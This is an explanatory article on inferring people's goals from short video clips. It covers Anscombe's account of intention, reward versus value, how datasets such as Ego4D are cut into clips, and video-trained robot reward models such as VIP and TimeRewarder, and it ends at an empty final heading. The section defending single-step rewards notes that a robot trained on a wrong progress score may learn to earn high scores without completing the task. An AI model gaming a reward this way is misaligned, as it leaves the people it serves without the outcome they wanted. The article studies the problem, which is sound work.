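# Telling Means from Ends in Short Video Clips of Human Activity

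## Means, ends and short clips

Telling means from ends in video is the problem of working out what a person's recorded actions are for. Researchers train robots and other AI systems on large collections of short clips of people cooking, cleaning and working, and some hope to learn from this footage what people want. A clip here is a recording of part of a longer activity, lasting from about a second to about a minute.

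A clip shows a woman chopping an onion. Before it began, she opened a drawer to get a knife for the chopping. After it ends, she will cook the onion into a soup to feed her family. She takes each step for the sake of the next, but the clip shows only the chopping. The cut-off is the moment the clip ends and later activity can no longer be seen. The purpose of the chopping comes after the cut-off.

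Most viewers who see a woman chopping vegetables in a kitchen will guess that she is preparing a meal, because they know what kitchens are usually used for. But the footage doesn't show which meal it is, who it is for, or whether there will be a meal at all. She could be a cookery student practising her cuts, or she could be chopping vegetables to unwind.

### Ends, means and the question "Why?"

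A terminal goal, or end, is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or means, is something a person wants because it leads to something else they want. Aristotle describes how such goals are ordered in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Bridle-making serves riding, riding serves military strategy, and strategy aims at victory; people pursue the lower ends for the sake of the higher ones. He also thought the ordering had to stop somewhere, because if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on forever and our desire would be "empty and vain".

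From there Aristotle argued for a single chief good, which he identified with happiness. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe criticised that step in *Intention* (1957). Every chain of reasons may stop somewhere without all of them stopping at the same place. The woman with the onion may want her family fed and also want a quiet evening, with neither serving the other. To learn what she wants, an observer needs some way of telling where each chain stops, but doesn't need to assume a supreme end.

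Some things are both means and ends. Aristotle's examples are honour, pleasure, reason and virtue, which people choose partly for the sake of happiness but would still choose "if nothing resulted from them". We can test chopping the same way, by asking whether she would go on if no soup came of it. Someone who enjoys cooking may well go on, and for that person chopping is both a means to dinner and an end. The distinction therefore applies to a person's reasons for wanting an activity rather than to the activity itself, and two people doing the same thing can have different reasons.

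Anscombe used the question "Why?" to move from means to ends. She defined intentional actions as those to which the question applies in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water, which he does to replenish a house's water supply, which he does to poison the people who live there. Each answer to "Why?" redescribes what he is doing and gives the intention behind the previous description. Anscombe held that the man performs one action under several descriptions, and Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, explains that the further descriptions are true because of circumstances outside the movement. Moving an arm counts as poisoning a household only given a pump, a pipe and a tainted source. Chopping an onion can likewise count as making soup because there is a pot of stock on the stove, but the stock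 is out of shot if the camera points at the chopping board.

The higher answers also tend to be about the future. Michael Thompson points out in his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), that one can often keep asking "Why?" until the answer no longer describes what is happening now. For example, "I'm chopping an onion" describes the present, but the reason for the chopping is "I'm going to feed the children," which describes the future. A camera can only film what is happening, so even a perfect recording up to the cut-off cannot show what such answers describe.

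A clip can still show some intentions. Anscombe observed that a plain description of what a man is doing is very often also a true description of what he intends, and a viewer of the onion clip can be fairly certain that the woman means to chop the onion. The viewer can't be as certain about the further ends an action serves. In one variant of Anscombe's pump example, the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. On her account, he is then not poisoning the household intentionally, although he pumps the same water with the same movements and the same knowledge as a willing poisoner would, and a film of the pumping could be the same in both cases.

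According to Anscombe, one can keep asking "What for?" until the person says in what respect the thing is desirable, after which the question has no further use. "Because they're hungry", for example, would normally end the questions. She added that no one such answer is compulsory, since good takes many forms. It is therefore risky to infer a person's final end from their immediate action.

### Reward and value

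Computer scientists usually express the same distinction in numbers with a Markov decision process, a model of acting in steps. It has states, such as a whole onion with the knife in the drawer, a chopped onion on the board, or soup on the table; actions, such as opening the drawer, chopping, or lighting the stove; and transition probabilities, the chances that an action in one state leads to another. For example, lighting the stove nearly always makes it hot, while leaving soup on the heat for an hour sometimes burns it.

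The model also has a reward function, which gives a number for how good each state or action is in itself. For a cook who cares only about feeding her family, the family at the table earns a high reward. The chopped onion earns nothing, or slightly less than nothing if onions make her eyes sting. The value function is a different number for the same state: the total reward expected from that state onwards. For a task that comes to an end,

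*V*(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

where *r*(*s*) is the reward of the present state *s*, *a* is the action she will take there, *P* is the chance of each possible next state *s*′, and the sum runs over those next states. The chopped onion has almost no reward and a good deal of value, because dinner usually follows from it.

Value depends on the transition probabilities, but reward does not. Suppose the gas fails while a cook is chopping an onion for soup. The value of having the onion chopped collapses because it can no longer become soup, but her reward function hasn't changed, since she still wants what she wanted a minute ago. Value also depends on what she will do next, so a chopped onion is worth little if she always wanders off halfway through cooking. Reward reflects only what she wants, while value also reflects her circumstances and habits. Someone who knows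 her rewards can therefore work out what is worth doing without gas, whereas someone who knows only her old values would still rate a chopped onion highly.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, define terminal and instrumental goals in these terms. (The processes they study never stop, so they subtract the best achievable average reward at each step before summing, and they assume optimal behavior from there on.) In their opening example, an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, in which case eating them is an end, or she may dislike them and eat them because she believes they are good for her health, in which case eating them is a means. Her one observed choice is compatible with both reasons, but the assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them and look for a healthier ice cream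 if she would rather have had dessert. Alice's reason in the second case also depends on a belief about the effects of vegetables that could be false.

### How the clips are made

The datasets that researchers use most differ in how much of the chain took place in front of the camera. At one extreme, the "something something" database had no chain to film. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) describe it in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*. They gave crowdworkers caption templates such as "Dropping [something] into [something]" and asked them to act these out with objects of their own choosing. They collected 108,499 clips lasting two to six seconds, with a mean of 4.03 seconds. A worker who picks up a shoe in one of these clips is acting out a template, and no outing follows. Goyal and colleagues kept the clips short because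 they wanted networks to learn basic physical facts, and they argued that a label can match the footage tightly only if it covers a short interval.

The original EPIC-KITCHENS recordings captured all or much of the chain from means to ends. For *Scaling Egocentric Vision*, Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2018) asked 32 people in four cities to wear a head-mounted camera on every visit to their kitchens for three days, recording from just before they entered until they were about to leave. The participants then watched their recordings and described the actions aloud in short phrases, with instructions to pair a verb with an object, as in "wash carrot". Crowdworkers marked where each action started and stopped, which produced 39,564 segments from 55 hours of video, with a mean length of 3.7 seconds.

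One transcript printed by Damen and colleagues covers about 37 seconds and contains six narrated actions: take onion, cut onion, peel onion, put peel in bin, peel onion, put peel in bin. None of the phrases includes the name of a dish. The participants also gave one sentence on the overall goal of each recording, but a system trained on the segments and their labels doesn't receive that sentence. Even a full recording may not cover a whole meal, because a cook who leaves the kitchen and comes back spreads the meal over several files. People also wash a few dishes in the middle of cooking, so neighbouring segments may serve different purposes.

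*Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) is far larger, with 3,670 hours of video from 931 people who wore cameras for one to ten hours at a time. A typical raw video lasts eight minutes. The team deliberately made long recordings, unlike earlier datasets of brief, isolated moments. Annotators watched the footage in five-minute pieces, summarised each piece, and then went through it again, pausing to write a sentence about each thing the wearer did. They averaged 13.2 sentences a minute.

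Each of those sentences has a single timestamp, with no start or end, so anyone who wants clips has to decide how much video to include around it. *Egocentric Video-Language Pretraining* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) centred a window on the timestamp and set its width in seconds to β/α, where β is the average gap between sentences in that video and α is the average of those gaps over the whole collection, 4.9 seconds. A video with a sentence every 4.9 seconds therefore yields one-second clips. The clips are shorter where annotators wrote more often, as they might for someone busy at a chopping board. A sentence every three seconds gives clips of about 0.6 seconds.

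The rule produced about 3.8 million clips with an average length of one second, long enough for a few strokes of the knife. Lin and colleagues cut them from 2,927 hours of footage. The clips total a little over 1,000 hours, so well over half of the footage is not in any clip. Other researchers cut four million Ego4D clips in the same way for *Learning Video Representations from Large Language Models* (2022).

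Clips are cut to fit a label made up of a verb and its object, so each clip isolates a single step. In Anscombe's terms, this keeps a description near the bottom of the series and discards the footage that would support the higher ones. Later training can isolate the step further. Lin and colleagues trained a network to match clips with sentences. They treated two clips as alike if their sentences shared a noun and a verb, and they used a neighbouring clip from the same video as a deliberate mismatch. This scheme groups chopping an onion for soup with chopping an onion for salad, and separates chopping the onion from tipping it into the pot. That is sensible for finding the clip that fits a sentence, since adjacent moments in one kitchen look much alike, but it is nearly the opposite of what someone interested in purposes would want.

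Later datasets use both shorter and longer clips. The 261,300 clips behind *Exo2Ego* (2025) average 0.68 seconds, and the shortest shows a dancer stepping her left foot forward. The training data for *EgoCaptioner* (2026), a captioning system for first-person video, combine eight sources whose mean clip lengths range from about 4 to 53 seconds, with an overall mean of 25.7 seconds. A half-minute clip will often show someone taking a knife out of a drawer as well as chopping with it, but seldom the soup they are making.

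### Who needs the distinction

A robot learning a single skill may not need to know the purpose of the action. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation learned from first-person footage, describes a robot's policy as the rule that picks its next movement. The policy takes in what the robot senses and, optionally, a task specification, such as an instruction or a picture of the desired result. Someone else therefore decides on the goal, such as chopped onion. According to the survey, the robot lacks physical information, because human video contains no robot commands and images alone do not determine the forces and contacts involved. The purpose still matters slightly, since onion can be chopped roughly for a blended soup but not for a garnish, but the person giving the instruction can specify this.

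A system meant to learn what people want could use inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Given the states, the actions and the transition probabilities, a program looks for rewards under which the person's actions make sense. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, discuss this method as a proposed way to teach AI systems human values, one that could in principle draw on any record of what people do, including YouTube videos.

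Steinhardt and Evans also worry that most available data consist of short snapshots of many different people, whereas seeing a long-term plan unfold calls for a continuous record of one person. Two people doing different things in these snapshots may have different plans, or they may be at different stages of the same one. A system can also predict behaviour well without understanding it. They imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. That is excellent accuracy for a machine that only has to anticipate the next movement, but an assistant that made the same mistake about the woman at the chopping board would bring her more onions to chop, even on an evening when she would have been glad to have soup someone else had made.

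## How reward models trained on video turn a clip's last frame into a goal

A robot that learns by trial and error needs feedback on how well it is doing, ideally after every movement. In a simulator, a programmer can compute this reward from the exact positions of the objects. Those positions aren't available in a real kitchen, and writing a reward by hand for each new task takes a lot of work. It takes less work to train a program to score progress from the order of frames in a clip of someone succeeding at a task, since later frames are usually closer to the finished result than earlier ones. The score also needs an endpoint, and the easiest one to use is the clip's last frame.

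### Value-Implicit Pre-training

Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP) is an early design of this kind, and researchers still compare newer ones against it. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained it without labels on about 72,000 clips from Ego4D's head-camera recordings, each 10 to 150 frames long. A training example can be any stretch of a clip, because Ma and colleagues reason that any part of a video is itself a valid video. VIP treats the last frame of that stretch as the goal, so one example may have a fully chopped onion as its goal, while another from the same clip has an onion with the knife halfway through it.

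The program then pays −1 for every frame until it reaches the goal frame:

*r*(*o*, *g*) = 0 if *o* = *g*, and −1 otherwise

where *o* is the current frame and *g* is the goal frame. Under this reward, a frame's value depends only on how many steps remain. VIP discounts each later step by a factor γ of 0.98, so a frame *K* steps before the goal has the value

*V* = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴷ⁻¹) = −(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)

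A frame one step from the goal has a value of −1, and a frame 20 steps away has a value of about −16.6.

Programs that learn what to do usually need a record of actions, such as motor commands, which human video doesn't contain. Ma and colleagues avoided this requirement by converting the search for the best actions into its mathematical dual, a related problem that involves only values and pairs of consecutive frames. The conversion assumes that each action has only one possible outcome.

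A neural network φ turns each frame into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. VIP defines a frame's value as minus the distance between its embedding and the goal's, or −‖φ(*o*) − φ(*g*)‖. Training pulls together the embeddings of the first and last frames of each stretch of video. It also penalises deviations from the rule that a frame's value equals −1 plus γ times the next frame's value. The pull alone could collapse all the frames onto a single point, but the rule subtracts 1 at every step, which spreads the frames out in order. After training, the distance to the last frame tends to shrink smoothly as a clip plays.

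To use the network, a designer freezes it and supplies a goal image, which is a picture of the desired result. The robot's reward for each step is the reduction in distance:

*R*(*o*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁; *g*) = ‖φ(*o*ₜ) − φ(*g*)‖ − ‖φ(*o*ₜ₊₁) − φ(*g*)‖

The agent gets a positive reward for a step that brings the camera view closer to the goal image and a negative reward for one that moves it further away. This is a form of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for progress toward a goal.

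Ma and colleagues tested VIP on a simulated robot arm with 12 kitchen tasks, each seen from three camera angles. A search program tried sequences of movements and kept those that earned the most reward. With VIP's reward, the program succeeded about 30% of the time, and about 45% when it could try more sequences. With rewards from other pretrained networks, more search often lowered the success rate, because the program found movements that scored well without advancing the task.

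The VIP paper also describes training a real robot arm on four tasks with about 20 demonstrations each, using VIP's reward to give more weight to the movements that made the most progress. In 10 attempts at each task, the arm closed a drawer 10 times, pushed a bottle into place 9 times, folded a towel 9 times and placed a toy melon 6 times. Plain imitation, with the same visual network but no reward, succeeded 5, 5, 2 and 1 times. The samples are small, but the reward roughly doubled the successes on the drawer and the bottle, and raised them more than fourfold on the towel and the melon, which take several stages.

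In the simulated tests, each goal image was the last frame of a demonstration of the arm's task. The experiments therefore show that distances learned from video of people's kitchens can guide a robot towards a picture someone has chosen. They didn't test whether the last frame of an Ego4D clip shows what the person wearing the camera wanted.

### Shuffled frames and pairs of frames

Generative Value Learning (GVL) gets its scores from a general-purpose vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed 30 frames from a video to Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with a description of the task, and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each frame. When the frames were in order, the model tended to give steadily rising percentages whether or not the attempt had succeeded. They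 therefore shuffled the frames, leaving only the first in a known position, so that the model had to judge progress from what each frame showed.

GVL's answers are checked against expert videos, where the correct value of frame *t* in a video of *T* frames is taken to be *t*/*T*. Value-Order Correlation compares the ranking of the predicted scores with the true order of the frames, and runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for perfect order. GVL averaged 0.74 on one large set of robot demonstrations. On 250 harder two-armed tasks, the median was 0.12, rising to 0.37 when the model first saw one worked example of the same task. The worked example could also be a video of a person doing the task, so human footage can improve scores on robot videos without further training.

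Ma and colleagues used the scores to weight demonstrations for seven tasks on a real robot. The robot did better on four, the same on one, and worse on the two with the lowest correlations. The researchers also warn that their measure suits tasks whose frames have a unique order, which wiping and stirring may not have.

In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) went back to training a dedicated network on the timing of frames, partly because they had found a flaw in VIP. They proved that the loss in VIP's published code has no lower bound, since a network can keep reducing it by scaling up all its distances. In practice the distances were often roughly proportional to the right ones, but this was not guaranteed.

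TimeRewarder takes two frames and predicts how far apart they are as a fraction of the whole video. For frames *u* and *v* of a video with *T* frames, the training target is

*d* = (*v* − *u*)/(*T* − 1)

In a video of 101 frames, going from frame 11 to frame 31 counts as 0.2 progress, and going back from frame 31 to frame 11 counts as −0.2. Liu and colleagues trained the network on pairs in both directions, which gave it examples of lost progress even though every video showed a success. When the robot practises, its reward for each step is the predicted distance between the frames before and after it, plus a bonus if a separate signal indicates that the task is complete.

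TimeRewarder was tested on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer and dropping a basketball into a basket. Each task came with 100 demonstration videos, and the robot had 200,000 steps of practice. TimeRewarder reached nearly perfect success on nine of the ten tasks. It also beat every other method on nine, in both final success and speed of learning. On nine tasks it outperformed the detailed reward that Meta-World's designers wrote by hand, perhaps because that reward gives little guidance before the arm touches anything.

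Human video also helped. For three tasks, Liu and colleagues combined 20 videos of people with a single robot demonstration. Either source alone gave low success rates, but combining them gave much higher ones. When they removed the separate success signal, the robot learned to do parts of the tasks but never completed one in this amount of practice.

TimeRewarder has trouble with back-and-forth movements. A hand reaching towards a drawer can look the same as the hand withdrawing after putting something inside. If one of these moments is four steps from the end and the other is one step from it, a network given single frames will predict about 2.5 steps for both. Liu and colleagues suggest giving it a short history of frames. Chopping poses the same problem because a raised knife looks much the same before each cut, although the growing pile of chopped onion helps to tell the moments apart.

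### How the cut sets the score

Suppose a camera films a woman from when she starts chopping an onion until she puts soup on the table ten minutes later. The chopping takes 20 seconds. If someone saves those 20 seconds as a clip, the last frame shows the chopped onion and has a normalised time of 20/20 = 1.0. In the full recording, the same frame has a normalised time of 20/600, or about 0.03. So the same picture gets the score of a finished task in the clip and of a barely started one in the full recording.

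| The frame "onion chopped" | 20-second clip | 10-minute recording |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised time | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| Seconds until the end | 0 | 580 |
| Ideal VIP value, at one frame a second | 0 | about −50 |
| Total VIP reward for the chopping | 16.6 | about 0.0001 |

The rewards change along with the scores. At one frame a second, TimeRewarder's training target for each second of chopping is 1/20 in the clip and 1/600 in the recording. VIP's rewards change far more because of its discounting. When the goal is the chopped onion, a perfectly trained network would give the whole onion a value of −16.6 and the chopped onion a value of 0, so the reward for chopping is 16.6. When the goal is soup on the table, both are so many steps from the goal that their values are almost equal, at −49.9997 and −49.9996. VIP's actual training clips were too short to include a goal that distant.

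In *HINT* (2026), which describes a robot manipulation system, annotators mark the first frame *s* and the last frame *e* of each segment, and software gives frame *t* the score (*t* − *s*)/(*e* − *s*). The first frame gets 0 and the last gets 1, whatever they show. If an annotator later moves a boundary, the software recalculates the scores.

One alternative is to label frames with the time remaining, as Zhong and Lee (2026) did in *Progress Predicts Policy* for a task in which a robot arm has to flip and straighten a doll that starts in a random pose. With fractions, a doll that needs two seconds of work would start with the same score as one that needs ten. With time remaining, their starting scores differ. A frame's label then no longer depends on where the clip begins, but it still depends on where the clip ends, since the chopped onion is 0 seconds from the end of one video and 580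 from the end of the other. Zhong and Lee say that their labels measure progress relative to a demonstration and don't guarantee physical progress.

Pooling many videos doesn't remove the dependence either. *UR-VC* (2026) observes that the same physical state appears at different normalised times because people work at different speeds, pause, or recover from mistakes in different ways, so it corrects each label using the labels of matching states in other recordings. That makes sense when every recording shows the same task from start to finish, because the differences in timing are mostly noise. But if half the matching onions came from 20-second clips and half from ten-minute soup recordings, the average score would be about 0.52, which is wrong for both.

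Value-Order Correlation can't detect the problem because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. If one model's scores rise from 0 to 1 during the chopping and another's rise from 0 to 0.03, both get a perfect correlation of 1.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents*, object to using last frames as goals for a different reason. In clips of human activity, the action may finish early, and the last frame may then show something irrelevant. They criticise an earlier method, LIV, for matching a clip's description to its final frame. Their own method has no goal frame. It learns that frames close together in time should fit the description about equally well, and that the difference should grow with the gap between them. In tests with only five demonstrations per task, it improved robot performance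 by up to 49%. This is a good remedy for badly placed boundaries. An annotator could also fix them by ending the clip at the exact moment the last slice fell, but the purpose of the chopping would still come after the cut-off.

### Supplied goals and inferred goals

Whether the cut matters depends on where the goal comes from. VIP's network learns how far apart the frames are in many different pairs, so a frame of half-chopped onion may be the goal in one training example and an intermediate step in another. The network therefore doesn't learn that any particular frame shows what people want. A designer who gives it a picture of chopped onion is choosing the goal, without claiming anything about what the woman in the video wanted.

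The same is true of the main experiments with the later systems. In GVL, a person describes the task in words. TimeRewarder takes no goal image, so it learns which direction counts as forward entirely from its videos, but Liu and colleagues chose videos of a particular task and supplied the signal for success. GVL did use the last frame as the goal for robot recordings that had no description. Most of these recordings came from people demonstrating a task for a robot, so the last frame was a reasonable guess at what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

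Suppose a designer wants an assistant to learn what the woman wants from the 20-second clip, and uses its last frame as the goal. If she only wants to feed her family, the chopped onion has value but almost no reward. Under VIP's rule, the chopped onion is the only frame without a penalty, and the whole onion is valuable because it leads to the chopped one, so a step toward the meal is treated as the goal. The network may have measured the distance between the two frames perfectly. The mistake is in the choice of *g*, which whoever cut the clip made in this case.

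That person may not have been trying to mark an end of any kind. For example, the one-second Ego4D windows that Lin and colleagues cut stop about half a second after an annotator's timestamp, so the last frame might show a knife on its way down. A program that read its goals from these windows would conclude that the woman wanted a knife in mid-air, which is obviously wrong. A well-cut clip is more misleading because it might end on a neat pile of chopped onion, which looks like something a person might want.

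### What designers use in 2026

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), found that language was the most common way to specify a goal. Goal images and demonstrations show physical details that words leave out, but someone has to prepare them, and changes of viewpoint or layout can make comparisons with them unreliable. VIP belongs to an older family of methods that learn from the order of frames, while GVL uses a general-purpose model without retraining it. Many recent systems instead fine-tune a vision-language model to answer questions about progress.

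Timing remains an important source of labels. In their survey of robot learning from first-person video, Wang and colleagues describe RynnValue, a recent system that learns the distance to a goal from timestamps, much as VIP does. They also describe Robometer, which combines progress labels with comparisons between whole attempts, including failed ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues criticise timing labels because they rest on the assumption that progress is steady over time, when a cook may spend a minute looking for a pan and then finish a step in seconds.

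Another approach is to show the model a complete demonstration and ask where a new image falls within it. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 vision-language models this way on 3,325 images from robot tasks. The models could also answer "N/A" if the image didn't fit the demonstration. Most were unreliable, and many did much worse when the image came from a different camera angle. A small model the team trained for this task did better than most of the much larger ones. Here too, whoever picks the demonstration chooses the goal against which progress is measured. A picture of chopped onion should score close to 100% against a demonstration of chopping, but far less against one of making soup.

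A text description can stop the goal from depending on where the clip was cut, but only if it names the purpose. A model that understands cooking could rate the same frame of chopped onion as complete for "chop the onion" and as an early stage of "make onion soup". However, the descriptions attached to short clips mostly name single steps. *Event2Reward* (2026), for instance, describes a system whose timing labels run up to the moment when the accompanying instruction is complete and exclude everything afterwards. This is a sensible way to teach a model what an instruction means, but for a recording labelled "chop the onion", it would give the chopped onion a score of 1 and leave out the soup, just as a clip cut at that point would.

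### The case for rewarding a single step

An engineer could reply that a robot skill needs a reward for just one step. A robot learning to chop should get the full reward for a well-chopped onion, whatever happens to the onion next. If the reward depended on the soup, the robot would get a low reward for good chopping whenever the stock boiled over. A skill that doesn't depend on a purpose is also easier to reuse, since the same chopping works for soup or salad. A person or a planning program can decide which skill to use and when.

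Short goals are also easier to learn from. In the ten-minute recording, an ideal VIP reward for all 20 seconds of chopping was about 0.0001, which would be too small to distinguish from the errors of any real network. *SARM* (2025), which proposes rewards for long robot tasks, similarly argues that the distance to a single final goal often becomes uninformative or misleading over a task with several stages. Replacing every clip of chopping with a full recording of the meal might therefore leave a robot unable to learn either chopping or cooking.

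This is a convincing defence of VIP and TimeRewarder as tools for teaching skills, and their results support it, but it depends on somebody else choosing the goal. Wang and colleagues warn that a progress score built on the wrong goal can mislead, and that a robot trained on it may learn to earn high scores without completing the task. A wrong goal might not be noticed in training, because the robot could still perform well. For example, a robot could learn from the onion clip to chop quickly and neatly, and pass every test of chopping, even though the household wanted the onions chopped only to make soup.

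## Why the evidence in a clip fits both the means and the end

Without an instruction or a goal image, a program can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a person's goal from what they do. But a clip always fits at least two goals. A woman chopping an onion may be doing it for something that comes after the clip ends, or she may want the state she is in when it ends. Both explanations predict the same behaviour throughout the clip, including the same hesitations and mistakes, so watching it more closely doesn't help distinguish them.

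### The cut-off equivalence

Suppose a clip covers *n* steps of someone's life. She wants the largest total reward she can get, and she counts each later step a little less, by a discount factor γ. From the first frame onwards, her total is

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹*r*ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ*V*(*s*ₙ)

where *r*₀ to *r*ₙ₋₁ are the rewards during the clip, *s*ₙ is the state at the cut-off, and *V*(*s*ₙ) is the most she can expect to collect from that state onwards. Splitting the total in this way relies on Richard Bellman's principle of optimality: the later part of a best plan must itself be the best plan from the state where it begins. Whatever happens after the cut-off therefore affects her earlier choices only through the value of the state she will be in.

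A second person might care about nothing after the cut-off but receive a single reward of *V*(*s*ₙ) at that moment. Her total reward would be the same as the first person's. Every action at the last step before the cut-off would be worth the same to both of them, so every action at the step before that would be too, and so on back to the first frame. People don't always choose the best action, but if their chance of choosing an action depends only on what the actions are worth, the two would also make the same mistakes equally often.

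A viewer who wants to know which of the two is in the clip can use Bayes' rule:

odds after the clip = odds before the clip × (chance of this clip if she wants what comes later) ÷ (chance of this clip if she wants the state at the cut-off)

The clip is equally likely whether the person is chopping onions to make a meal or as an end in itself, so the viewer's answer should depend only on their prior, meaning what they believed before watching. Someone who thought that 19 in 20 people who chop onions are making a meal should think the same afterwards.

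Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a general version of this for tasks that last a fixed number of steps and end with a reward. They show that almost any values for the states along the way, provided they match the final reward, are consistent with some set of rewards that explains the observed behaviour. Marklund and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a reward function learned from people's comparisons of clips can end up rewarding states because of what they lead to.

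It is reasonable to give the second person almost no prior weight, since nobody wants something because a camera is about to stop. But an ordinary person can often take her place, as the onion example shows.

### The onion in numbers

Suppose that chopping and cooking each cost the cook 1 in effort, and that waiting is free. Soup pays 10 as soon as it is cooked, and the discount factor is 0.9. For a cook who wants only soup, the two states before the soup have these values:

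*V*(chopped) = −1 + 10 = 9

*V*(whole) = −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1

If she waits one step with the onion still whole, she can chop it on the next step, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 7.1 = 6.39. Chopping now is better by 0.71.

Suppose a cookery student gets a satisfaction of 8.1 from chopping an onion and nothing from soup. Chopping is worth −1 + 8.1 = 7.1 to her, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 7.1 = 6.39. Both values are the same as the soup-maker's, because a chopped onion one step away is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 to the soup-maker. The student doesn't care when the camera stops. A reward for chopping alone makes her match the soup-maker because every route to soup in this kitchen passes through a chopped onion. If there were another route, such as ordering soup by phone, she would need a reward for that as well.

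We need a rule for how people choose to turn these numbers into probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three rules that most programs of this kind assume. The first is that people always choose the best action. The second, called Boltzmann rationality or softmax, makes the probability of each action proportional to *e*<sup>β*Q*</sup>, where *Q* is the action's value and β is the strength of the preference for better actions. The third also allows for some randomness, but treats it as part of what the person is aiming for. Under softmax with β = 1, both cooks chop a whole onion with probability 0.670 at each step and wait with probability 0.330, so a clip in which the cook waits for a while and then chops is equally likely for both.

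The clip is evidence against some other purposes. Someone with no use for a chopped onion would lose 1 by chopping and nothing by waiting, so she would chop with a probability of only 0.269. Seeing the woman chop therefore favors her having a use for the chopped onion by about 2.5 to 1. A program can learn from the clip that a chopped onion is worth something to her, but not whether she wants it for its own sake.

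The two cooks are likely to act differently once the onion is chopped. For the soup-maker, cooking is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.1, so she cooks with a probability of 0.711. The student gains nothing from cooking, which is worth 1 less to her than waiting, so she cooks with a probability of 0.269. If the recording continues and shows the woman cooking, the odds shift towards soup by 0.711 to 0.269, or about 2.6 to 1. A viewer who began at 19 to 1 in favour of soup would move to about 50 to 1. If the clip came from a cookery school and the viewer began at 19 to 1 against soup, the odds would still be about 7 to 1 against. The evidence is this weak because the cooks are assumed to choose so erratically. With β = 5, they would choose the better action much more reliably, and the same step would favour soup by about 148 to 1. The clip of the chopping would favour neither explanation at any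 value of β.

A broken stove also distinguishes the soup-maker from the student, provided the cook knows it is broken. The soup-maker then has no reason to chop, but the student still does. A soup-maker who hasn't yet tried the stove will chop as usual. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café without knowing that it has already closed. A program that assumes people know everything relevant would conclude that this person wanted a walk.

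Real footage contains more than these three states. There may be a pot of stock simmering at the edge of the frame, which is good evidence against the student explanation because the student would have had no reason to put it there. The general result still holds, since someone could want a chopped onion beside a simmering pot for its own sake and would have made the same preparations. But few people want that, and each further sign of preparation makes the rival explanation more contrived. Human viewers are often right about the purpose of the activity in a short clip because the rival explanations that fit the frame involve unusual goals, which viewers know from experience are rare. A program needs a prior that gives such goals low probability, and one way to build it is to model plans as passing through subgoals.

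### What a complete recording leaves open

A recording that ran through to the soup would distinguish the soup-maker from the student, at least if the cooks were consistent enough, but it would not rule out every other explanation. Consider a tidy cook who gets 8.1 from chopping an onion and only 1 from soup, and who loses 0.9 for every step she leaves a chopped onion sitting out. With a whole onion in front of her, chopping is worth 7.1 and waiting is worth 6.39. Once the onion is chopped, cooking is worth −1 + 1 = 0 and waiting is worth −0.9. Cooking is better by 0.9, as it was for the soup-maker, so the tidy cook also goes on to cook with a probability of 0.711. No recording of this kitchen, however long, could distinguish the two women, although one is working for her soup and the other gets most of her satisfaction from the chopping.

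Potential shaping turns the soup-maker's rewards into the tidy cook's. It adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′, where Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Here Φ is 9 for the chopped onion and 0 for the other states. This moves reward from a later step to an earlier one without changing how much better or worse one plan is than another from the same state.

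Cao and colleagues prove that this freedom is unavoidable when a program has data on behaviour in only one set of circumstances. They assume that people choose somewhat randomly, in a way much like the softmax rule, and that the program is given the exact frequency of each action in each state. Even then, for any value function, exactly one reward function fits it and produces the observed behaviour. This is because the behaviour gives too few numbers to determine the rewards. In the onion kitchen, the cook has a choice between two actions in each of two states, so there are four rewards to find. Her behaviour gives only two numbers, the frequency of chopping and the frequency of cooking. The two missing numbers are the values of the whole onion and the chopped onion.

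A program still has to return an answer, and its designers may fill in the missing numbers without noticing. Cao and colleagues point out that many popular methods amount to assuming that every state has the same value, and so that the person never looks ahead. If a cook chops, such a method has to conclude that the cook likes chopping. It is therefore biased towards treating means as ends before it processes any video.

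They also describe a case in which a limited period of behaviour is enough. If the rewards don't change over time, the actions lead to sufficiently varied outcomes, and the program is given the final reward, it can recover the remaining rewards up to a constant. This might suit a board game with a fixed prize, but in a clip that ends on a chopped onion, the final reward is what the program has to infer.

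### Snapshots of many people

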